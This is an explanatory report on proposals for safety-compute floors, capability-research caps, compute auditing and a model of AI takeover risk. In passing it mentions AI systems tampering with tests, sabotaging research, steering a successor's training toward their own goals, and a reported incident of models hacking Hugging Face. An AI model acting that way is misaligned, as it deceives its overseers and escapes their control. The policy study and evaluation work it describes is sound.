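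EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6 percent of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. If research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, as estimates for 2025 suggest, safety work used a little under 4 percent of the total. A 5 percent floor would then require only slightly more safety work than Anthropic already did, though the company would have to publish all of it. A 25 percent floor would require about seven times as much. One week at one company is limited evidence, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that its figures would probably change if developers coordinated on pacing.

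### Publication instead of a definition

Regulators enforcing a minimum safety share would need some way to stop developers from counting capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, because a company knows far more about its experiments than any inspector would and most research will probably serve both purposes. Its solution, based on an idea from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, is to let developers use their safety compute however they like, provided they publish the work.

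If a developer spends $100 million of safety compute on finding a faster way to train models, it pays the full cost and its rivals can read the published results for free. It would do better to run that experiment on compute whose results it can keep secret. The auditor only has to check that the developer published the work, not classify it. This is a promising answer to relabelling, which nursing homes and hospitals could attempt because their own staff classified the costs and hours.

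Companies would publish all results and code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals how a model is built. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any progress in capabilities.

The publication requirement may make safety research less useful. A developer that has to publish its experiments will hesitate to use its best models and production code in them. It may study older or simpler systems, and the findings may not apply to its best models. Each exception to publication makes the research more relevant but also lets the developer hide capability work. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish, such as a test of how well a model can help someone build a weapon. Unless the auditors let the developer withhold such results, it would have to do this work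 on compute outside the required safety share, where the work would compete with capability research.

Publishing research doesn't make it good, either. A developer that resented the floor could publish thousands of low-effort, repetitive experiments and pass every audit. It could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits, which would have more reason to use it well, and the plan would count the donation towards the floor.

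The authors regard another design as competitive with theirs. A developer could keep its safety research private while auditors confirmed that it was safety research and estimated how much the company would gain from any capability insights. This would protect secrets, but regulators would again have to classify research.

Neither design gives developers much reason to use compute to monitor the models they already run. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that no research floor would cover. If monitoring doesn't count, a developer could free compute for published research by monitoring less. Hospitals and nursing homes made a similar substitution when they cut aides or cleaners whom the staffing ratios did not count.

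### A ceiling on risk

The August plan treats compute shares as a rough stand-in for the chance of catastrophe, which it would ideally limit directly. Outside assessors working inside each company would estimate the risk from its operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to stay below a ceiling.

Their example limits each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover to roughly 1 percent a month. They suppose that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of takeover. They think regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, the combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months.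 If regulation stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a combined risk of about 60 percent, and keeping the total at 40 percent would require a monthly ceiling of nearly 0.6 percent per company.

Even a 1 percent risk is enormous by the standards of other industries, as the authors acknowledge. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

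A risk ceiling would reward precautions that don't count toward a compute share. For example, a company could use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, or withdraw a model it caught trying to influence its successor's training. A constant compute share also gains most of its extra time early, while models are relatively weak. The authors would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

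A risk ceiling would require assessors to estimate the risk of something that has never happened, while companies pressed them for a low estimate. A government could also use these subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a percentage that applies to every company. And assessors who looked only a short way ahead might give companies little reason to fund safety research that takes years to produce results. These are strong practical reasons to begin with compute shares, even if a well-run risk ceiling would be better.

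### From a safety floor to a cap on capability research

In November the group moved from setting floors to capping capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers regularly publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then shift it away from capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on that research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

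They illustrate the shift with a hypothetical developer and a slightly looser cap.

| Use of compute | Before the cap | With a cap of about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap frees 46 percentage points of compute, but only 7 are assumed to go to other research, and the developer could comply by using all 46 to serve customers. A safety floor alone, by contrast, could leave capability research at 66 percent.

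The August plan had closed both gaps with two floors that guaranteed safety research a quarter of compute and left 5 percent for capabilities. The plan assumed that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capabilities would. The 15 percent cap is looser and doesn't guarantee any compute for safety research.

A cap on capability compute handles doubtful cases more cautiously than a minimum safety share. Larsen and Dean count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capability research than too little. Under such a definition, a company cannot comply by pointing to the safety benefits of a mixed project. However,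 useful mixed projects, such as making models follow instructions more reliably, have to compete with other capability work for the compute allowed under the cap.

A percentage cap also allows more capability research as a company's total compute grows. Cutting capability research from 66 to 15 percent of compute divides it by 4.4, so it would return to its original level once the developer's total compute had grown 4.4 times. If total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for a hypothetical developer, that would take about 13 months. To hold capability research at the reduced level, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap.

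The group prefers a cap on research compute to a delay on large training runs alone. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that researchers would keep finding better algorithms during such a delay. Developers could then apply them all at once when training resumed, and China might steal them in the meantime. A cap on research compute also slows the search for algorithms.

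Other rules could also slow that search. One would let developers use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In August the group advised governments to choose between this lag and the compute floors. By 24 November, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged a cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, and thought governments would ideally use both. The cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would do more in the long term.

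Pachocki has suggested a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because companies could game the measure (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

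### Twenty-five percent at a set level of capability

ptd ties a safety floor to what AI can do. Developers would commit to giving safety 25 percent of their compute by the time models reached 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as capabilities rose further. This addresses a weakness of ordinary share rules, which stay the same however dangerous a company's models become.

The choice of 205 rests on a comparison between disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl nuclear accident at $700 billion, and the damage from arguably the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so a model scoring 205 would be 147 times as dangerous (7.2 doublings). An attack 147 times as damaging as the Binance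 hack would cause between $440 billion and $880 billion in damage.

ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. It comes from an older relationship between the index and the length of tasks that AI can complete, and a model that works on its own for twice as long will not necessarily do twice as much damage. If danger doubled every ten points instead, a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would correspond to a score of about 241.

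The 25 percent figure also comes from nuclear power. ptd says safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs, as a lower bound, and takes the midpoint. But that share is a result of safety rules. Regulators require particular protections, and the share depends on what those cost to build. An owner could spend a quarter of the budget on fences and guards, and the plant would still be unsafe if it had no emergency cooling.

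The percentage also depends on what one counts. The American Nuclear Society notes that regulators' quality requirements often lead owners to buy costlier components even for systems with no safety function. Delays raise the cost of quality control too. So the percentage reflects purchasing decisions and slow construction as well as protection against accidents.

AI safety research is also less certain to work than a cooling system that engineers understand. The nuclear comparison shows that an industry can spend a large part of its budget on safety and still operate, but it gives no reason to think that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety would make an AI developer safe.

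The commitment would also come late. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI outperforms top experts at 210 points, only one doubling after 205 on ptd's scale. ptd concedes that 25 percent at that stage looks like "a bad joke" compared with the group's compute plans, but argues that companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

### Competition with China

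American rules would not bind Chinese developers, who could catch up while American ones held back. The August plan estimated the American lead at four to eight months. It predicted that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If China came too close, the United States could speed up again.

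In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) thinks compute matters more than a lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American lab could do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models, since extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally. The American lab could therefore give up some of that compute and still keep pace.

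How much research compute an American lab could give up without falling behind a Chinese rival depends on the rule. If the Chinese lab put half of its compute into capability research, an American lab with 3.5 times the compute could match it with about 14 percent of its own. A 15 percent cap on capability research would use up nearly all of the American lab's advantage. If the Chinese lab put in two thirds, the capped American lab would have about a fifth less research compute than its rival. Under the August plan's 5 percent cap, it would have about a third as much as a Chinese lab that put in half. Parrack's argument is therefore much stronger for a safety floor alone. Even if an American lab raised safety research from 4 to 25 percent by taking compute only from capability research, it would still have far more research compute than its rival.

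Under the stricter limits, the case depends on the existing lead, which Chinese companies could erase by stealing models or algorithms. Parrack says American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state and that a slower pace would give them time to do so. Parrack also argues that rushing has already set OpenAI back by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. That is plausible, but a compute share might not have prevented those setbacks.

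Parrack considers two ways the compute advantage could shrink. China could pool its companies' chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or American chip export controls could fail. Chinese developers could also read the published safety research. That would be welcome if it made their models safer, but less so if it showed them how to make the models more capable. The August plan limits publication to safety research partly because of this risk, although its authors favour publishing all AI research under an international agreement.

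### Arbitrary numbers, wasted compute and too few researchers

Critics can fairly call the percentages arbitrary. Within four months, members of the AI Futures Project used 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent as examples of the share of compute that capability research might keep. The group says regulators should measure progress and adjust the limit. California's nurse ratios were probably based as much on negotiation as on science, but they still raised staffing.

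Adjustment helps only if developers report their figures honestly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. He would combine them with safety standards that developers must meet before going further and with limits on how fast capabilities may advance.

The compute could also go to waste, though this seems unlikely for the part that moves to customers. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so developers could probably sell what they did not use for research. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift more of its compute from research to serving customers anyway.

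Waste is a more serious risk in safety research, where a developer has to use the compute even if it has no good experiments to run. Starting the minimum at 5 percent limits the waste. A cap on capability research avoids it, because a developer without worthwhile safety projects can use the compute to serve customers instead, but a cap also removes the pressure to find such projects.

There may also be too few safety researchers to use a quarter of a developer's compute. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its compute from about 4 percent to 25 percent without adding safety researchers, each one would have roughly seven times as much compute. Some could use it, since certain experiments need very large models. Anthropic has begun transferring technical staff from capability teams to safety teams, which suggests that some of the additional researchers needed already work at these companies.

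AI agents could do much of the rest. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven work accounted for about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the July week, and the August plan would impose its strictest limits only when AI could do all of the coding. But the plan also predicts that AI systems will become able to sabotage research and to shape the next model to suit their own goals. People would therefore have to check the agents' safety research, and a larger share of compute would mean more research to check.

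## Counting safety compute and checking the count

A regulator can enforce a 25 percent safety floor or a 15 percent cap on capability research only if someone can measure how much compute a developer gave to each kind of work. That requires a rule for sorting the work and a reliable record of what the chips ran. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project and other researchers published detailed proposals for both.

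### Why one experiment can serve both purposes

Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do things its user never asked for, such as deleting files. It also makes the model a better product and more helpful to the engineers building its successor, so a developer could honestly count the training run as either safety work or capability work.

Other cases are just as hard to classify. A coding agent may pass a test by changing the test instead of fixing the program. Training it not to do this makes it more honest and also a better programmer. To find out whether a model could break into a company's network, evaluators build realistic practice networks, which the developer could later use to train its next model.

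The overlap between safety and capabilities research will probably grow as AI does more of the work. An August 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to propose and test hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. A model that can do this for safety can probably do it for capabilities too, so compute spent on building an automated safety researcher, as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do, would also bring an automated capabilities researcher closer.

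Regulators can't use safety test scores to determine whether compute went to safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety tests rose with general capability, so a developer could raise them just by training a stronger model. The higher scores may reflect a real gain in safety, since a model that understands requests better may make fewer dangerous mistakes. The paper proposed defining safety research by goals that are measurably distinct from general gains in capability. That standard would probably exclude the instruction-following run, even if the run did make the model safer.

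### Counting doubtful work as capability research

Westover and Sheffield set three aims for a definition of "capabilities activities". Restricting the compute developers use for these activities should substantially slow AI progress. It should still do so when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the definition. Experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

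Counting everything an AI company does as a capability activity would meet all three aims. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because it would let developers use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both of these exemptions if auditors found the definition too hard to apply.

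Dropping the safety exemption might suit a cap on capability research, but it would make a safety floor meaningless, because no research would count towards it. The preference for counting doubtful work as capability research also affects floors and caps differently. Suppose a developer gives 10 percent of its compute to research that helps only safety and 15 percent to mixed projects. It meets a 25 percent floor if the mixed projects count as safety; otherwise, it must devote another 15 percent of its compute to safety work with little value for capabilities.

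Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point to the opposite danger, that a law could discourage developers from reducing risks responsibly. Avoiding this is one aim of the seven principles they propose for laws that apply above a set cost or amount of compute. Under a cap on capability research, the harm to mixed projects depends on how tight the cap is. If the cap is 20 percent of compute, a developer has room for a valuable mixed project, but at 5 percent it may have to choose between that project and its next model.

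Larsen and Dean define capability compute as any compute with a positive effect on capabilities. Their central cases include experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and running AI inside the company for any of these purposes. Research counts as capability research unless its effect on capabilities is minimal. Their wording suggests the following answers in hard cases.

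| Work | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Capability research | It makes the model more useful as well as safer |
| Training a coding agent not to tamper with tests | Capability research | It also makes the agent a better programmer |
| Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities | Other research | It has little effect on capabilities, unless the company later trains on the tests |
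| Checking customers' requests for misuse | Safeguard classifiers | This has its own category |
| Answering customers, then training on the answers | Capability research | The work feeds into a later model |
| Running AI agents that write code for a safety experiment | Internal use for safety | It would move to capability research if the code also sped up training |

The last case could cause the most arguments, because the same agent may write code for both kinds of experiment in one afternoon. Westover and Sheffield would treat work that uses very little compute as negligible, which would at least spare auditors many small disputes.

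A definition that covered only the largest training runs would be easier to apply but would miss much of what makes models stronger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes how AI development has changed since the EU drafted its AI Act, when pre-training, the first stage of training, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now also rely heavily on AI-generated data, training models with other models' outputs, and later training that teaches models to reason.

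### From chip logs to a published percentage

Larsen and Dean propose a system of regular audited reports, which they call verified compute allocation disclosure. A developer would first log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the time and the chip-hours used. For a research job, the log would also include the code, the datasets, the person responsible and links to any AI agents involved. AI agents now launch experiments themselves, so without these links between jobs, an auditor could face thousands of jobs with no obvious purpose. For customer work, the log would include the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trained on the result. It would normally include the conversation too, but some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep it, so auditors would know less about what those customers' compute was for.

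Next, the developer would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as the work that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, does in an hour. Suppose safety research uses 200 hours on H100s while capability research uses 800 hours on chips that are three times as fast. Safety has 20 percent of the chip-hours but only 200 of 2,600 H100-hours, or 7.7 percent. This conversion would expose a developer that gave its safety researchers the oldest machines, as OpenAI reportedly did. But how much faster one chip is than another depends on the task. If the faster chips were only twice as fast as H100s at the work being done, safety's share would be 11.1 percent. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that developers publish their conversion ratios.

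AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into categories. The developer would also estimate idle compute, which includes spare chips, chips out of service and new racks not yet running.

In Larsen and Dean's example of a developer before any cap applies, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research and another 2 percent to customer work that the company later trains on. Other customer work takes 19 percent, and misuse classifiers and other research take 4 percent each.

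Even with these figures, the company's safety share is unclear. If all the other research concerns safety, the share is 4 percent of total compute but almost 6 percent of research compute. If misuse classifiers also count as safety, it is 8 percent of the total. If some of the other research is ordinary product development, the share is below 4 percent. Regulators could use these categories to cap capability research, but a minimum safety share would require a separate line for safety research and a stated total to measure it against.

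The developer would publish its report perhaps every two weeks. In it, the developer would give the percentages, explain its method, list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate its error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had not classified as capability research. A project's chance of being sampled would be proportional to the compute it used.

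Such a sample would reveal large errors quickly. If the developer had wrongly classified a tenth of this compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. If it had misclassified only a fiftieth, the chance would be about 45 percent in one report and 91 percent over four, assuming independent samples. But the developer writes the descriptions, and a vague or flattering one could hide the error from readers. An auditor who can see the code and datasets has a much better chance of finding it.

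### What the auditor has to find out

Lifland divides the auditor's work into two tasks: confirming that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed split, and making sure the developer isn't using compute the auditor can't see. An auditor could classify every logged job correctly and still miss a data centre that never appeared in the log.

The second task matters for much more than safety floors. If a law let developers use only older models for AI research, for example, an auditor who didn't know about all of a company's chips could not rule out that it was running its newest model on the chips the auditor had missed. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal to slow AI development needs this kind of check, including proposals that require particular safeguards instead of limiting compute.

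Larsen and Dean are most concerned about capability work done on outside compute and capability work classified as something else. Executives could deceive the auditor about either, or employees could do so without the executives' knowledge. Work can also be misclassified without deliberate deception, because staff who know which category their managers prefer may choose it in doubtful cases. Nursing homes' payroll records have a similar limit, since they show who was at work but not what work they did.

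Larsen and Dean say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A developer that only publishes its split has some reason to overstate its safety share, and it has more reason when the figure decides whether it can train its next model. Larsen and Dean argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure to misreport. The 6 percent figure is an estimate from a proposal rather than a trial result, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

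Whether a 6 percent error is small enough depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 percent of all the developer's compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capability research could be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than a 15 percent cap allows. A 25 percent floor for safety research would guarantee at least 19 percent. A low floor would be the hardest of the proposed rules to enforce, because a company that reported 5 percent might be doing no safety research. If the error is instead 6 percent of the reported figure, the company that reported 15 percent would be using less than 16 percent, and almost any of the proposed rules would be enforceable.

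Companies could build the system before any limit applies. Larsen and Dean expect that a tested system would make later regulation quicker to write, and that a company slowing down voluntarily could use it to prove to competitors that it was doing so. This seems sensible, though a system that worked when nothing depended on it could still fail once there was a cap to enforce.

### Who could do the auditing

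The AI Futures Project lists several possible auditors. The government could certify independent firms, much as it approves the bodies that accredit colleges. It could also create its own agency, though Congress might have to pass a law before the agency could compel audits. Representatives of rival companies could also serve as auditors. They would understand the work best and have a strong incentive to be thorough, but they would also see their competitor's secrets.

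AI auditors could help with that problem because a company can shut one down and erase its memory after it has read confidential code, which isn't possible with a human auditor. Someone would still have to ensure that the AI auditor was reliable and that neither its developer nor the company being audited had influenced its findings.

Auditors also need access that lets them find hidden compute. Answers to a fixed set of questions would not be enough, but access like an employee's would let an auditor read the logs and talk to the engineers who ran the jobs. Auditors could also measure traffic on the data centre's network directly, though a crude version of this might expose customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside each company, backed by government enforcement, should be sufficient for American rules. An agreement with China would need stronger checks built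 into the hardware, because a state can hide or alter equipment more easily than a company can.

IFP would also place federal staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside the companies, and it recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the center. Their main job would be to keep the government informed about research projects and risk management, but they could also learn how a company divides its compute.

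### Evaluators already inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already have this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

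On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. He finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitment under the White House accord, which suggests that the accord requires less than Altman promised.

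Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access throughout development. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument applies even more clearly to compute. A developer uses compute every day, and an auditor who arrived just before a release would have to reconstruct months of use from whatever records the company had kept.

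The public may also see little of an evaluator's evidence, as the first major report from inside Anthropic shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have read it differently.

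A compute audit could be easier to publish, because a few percentages reveal less than the details of a research programme. Yet Anthropic gives compute information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Larsen and Dean's project descriptions would be even more sensitive, and if a company could redact them, outsiders could not judge its classifications. If the auditor reported only to a regulator, the regulator could still enforce a limit, but the public would have to trust them both without being able to check either. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification.

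IFP thinks companies should publish breakdowns of their compute. It considers concerns about commercial secrets manageable because leading developers probably already know much of the underlying science. But it opposes making publication a legal requirement and would limit compulsory public disclosure to matters of risk management. IFP says federal and state law currently requires very little disclosure of this kind. Under its approach, a developer that devotes a small share of its compute to safety could decline to publish the figure, so voluntary disclosure would mainly provide information about companies with higher shares.

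### Penalties for false reports

Larsen and Dean want developers to publish their figures in documents where false statements are punishable by law. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move the figures as soon as possible to financial disclosures or to a regulation with serious penalties. A publicly traded company that misleads investors can face lawsuits from them and action by the securities regulator. Larsen and Dean expect this liability to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and directors would want to be sure they were not signing something false.

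Whistleblowers could supply evidence that is missing from the logs. The AI Futures Project suggests that harsh penalties, along with interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers, might be enough to verify how much compute a company uses for customers, though it would still prefer auditors on site. SB 53 already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law or a catastrophic danger. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a hidden data centre, which many engineers would have to help run, than a generous classification of compute as safety, which the people involved may sincerely believe is correct.

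Prosecutors would face the same difficulty, because a company accused of misclassifying research could reply that the definition was vague and that its report had admitted a margin of error. Larsen and Dean therefore recommend that each report state that the company is not doing capability work on outside compute or classifying it as something else. The claim about outside compute would be much easier to disprove in court than a percentage.

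## An economic model of how far a safety share would reduce risk

Even if auditors could measure safety compute perfectly, a minimum share would be worth having only if the extra compute made a catastrophe less likely. Gan has built a mathematical model of how safety compute affects that risk. It indicates how much a given share would reduce the risk if the model's inputs were right, and which inputs affect the results most. Those inputs are judgements, so the results are not forecasts.

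### Speed, danger and knowledge

The model follows one developer through the AI Futures Project's scenario, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. This "takeoff period," as Gan calls it, lasts 18 months if the developer keeps its starting split of compute: 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

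The pace of progress depends on how good the current model is at research and on how much compute the developer gives it:

pace = research ability of the current model × √(research share × total compute)

Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, an elasticity of one half. If the developer halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the pace falls to √0.5, or about 71 percent, of what it would have been. Growing compute also limits the delay, because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. It finishes in month 22, four months late. If compute were not growing, it would finish seven and a half months late.

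In Gan's economic model, half of the danger comes from using a powerful AI model and half from training a stronger one. Danger rises with capability, and three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a developer at full speed crosses in the last three months. Gan sets the total danger so that this developer has a 75 percent chance of losing control of its AI, as in the scenario.

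Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%))

danger = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−knowledge)

The first ½ represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer learns from studying models already in use. At a 5 percent share, a year of research adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the danger at any later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would be without that knowledge. At a 14.8 percent share, a year adds 1.40 units and cuts the danger to 25 percent of that baseline. Nearly tripling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

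### A constant share and an early one

Gan first considers taking the extra safety compute from customers, while limiting their loss to 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period. Gan assumes that this value rises with the square root of customers' compute, so their share of compute can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent before the loss reaches the limit. In the model, moving that compute to safety raises the safety share to 14.8 percent and lowers the catastrophe risk from 75 to 57.7 percent.

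Spending the safety compute early lowers the risk further at the same cost to customers. In the table, capability research keeps 50 percent of compute throughout, so every new capability arrives on its original date. The last row applies Gan's equations to the 25 percent floor that campaigners have proposed.

| Safety share | Customers' share | Customers' loss of value | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
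| 5% throughout | 45% | None | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 35.2% | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until about month 12, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 11.5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by about month 15 | The remainder | 11.5% | 51.0% |
| 25% throughout | 25% | About 25% | About 46% |

Early safety research helps more because most of the danger comes at the end, so research done early protects against nearly all of it. It also takes less away from customers, because each percentage point of compute provides less service at the start, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models.

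The AI Futures Project's floor and ptd's commitment do the reverse, leaving most of the safety compute until later. In Gan's model this order costs more, though there can be good reasons to start low, such as testing the rules before much depends on them.

The advantage of starting early could disappear if safety research became much more productive as AI improved. Gan calculates that saving compute for later could make sense only if this productivity more than tripled over the period. That is possible if AI systems take over the research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped they would.

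The model does not determine how large the safety share should be, because Gan chose the limit on customers' losses that produces the 14.8 percent figure. In most of the scenarios in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. But that is a budget for a whole economy, and it does not translate into a share of one developer's compute.

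### When capability research should supply the compute

Taking compute from capability research also slows the developer down, which gives it more time to build up safety knowledge before it reaches each dangerous stage. However, the developer then spends longer at each stage, which adds some danger. On balance, Gan finds that, starting from the 14.8 percent share, a further percentage point of safety compute taken from capability research reduces total danger 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

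The disadvantage is that each percentage point taken from capability research postpones the end of the period by about 0.11 months. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when it finishes.

Whether the extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much of the released compute customers could use. If they could use all of it, they would receive 95 percent of the developer's compute after the period ended. They would lose a lot from delay, so the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they could never use more than 45 percent, they would lose little from delay, and it should come from capability research. The best constant split would then be 40.7 percent for capability research, 14.3 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, which would lower the risk to 54.8 percent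 and delay progress by at most 1.2 months. The better source changes from capability research to customers once customers could use 63.5 percent.

If capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute, then however much compute customers could use, a developer loses less by taking safety compute from research than from customers, because giving up one percentage point slows research only a little. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. That is a reasonable reading, but the 73 percent of compute spending that did not go to serving paying customers was not all research, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

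A larger safety share also strengthens the case for slowing capability research. As customers give up more compute, they lose more value with each further percentage point. Once they have lost about 30 percent of the value of their services, taking compute from capability research instead would sacrifice less value, even if customers could use everything that research would later release. A 25 percent safety share taken entirely from customers would keep their loss just under 30 percent.

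### Fixing the share in advance

A law would have to set the share before anyone knew how well safety research worked. Gan tests how much this ignorance would matter in 13 versions of the model, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its findings apply to stronger AI models and whether it also advances capabilities. In each version, Gan compares one fixed split with the best split a fully informed regulator could choose.

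In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capabilities, the fixed split is at most 0.28 percentage points worse. The limit on customers' losses determines which splits are allowed, and the best of those is nearly the same in every version. This is a point in favour of simple rules, but the comparison covers only constant shares, and a share that starts high and falls does better.

In the other three versions, safety work also advances capabilities, and each unit of safety compute contributes as much to them as a fifth of a unit of capability compute. If nothing else changes, this overlap raises the risk under a fixed safety share of 14.5 percent only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But a regulator who knew about the overlap could have got the risk 5.4 points lower by requiring more safety research. The overlap brings better models sooner, so customers would have lost less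 from a stricter requirement than the regulator expected.

The overlap does little direct harm because capability research already has half of the compute, and the overlap adds the equivalent of only about 3 percentage points. But if a law held capability research to 5 percent and gave safety 25 percent, the same overlap would add the equivalent of 5 points, doubling the effective amount of capability research. The boundary between safety and capability work therefore matters most under the strictest proposals.

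### Which assumptions matter

The 75 percent risk is an assumption of the model, and many researchers would put it far lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, although those don't assume a rapid takeoff. Starting from 25 percent, the constant share lowers the risk to 16.3 percent and the early one to 13.8 percent. Starting from 10 percent, they lower it to 6.3 and 5.3 percent. In every case, the constant share removes 38 percent of the danger added up over the whole period. Someone who thinks the risk is small can therefore accept the model's estimate of how much a safety share helps and still think it costs too much.

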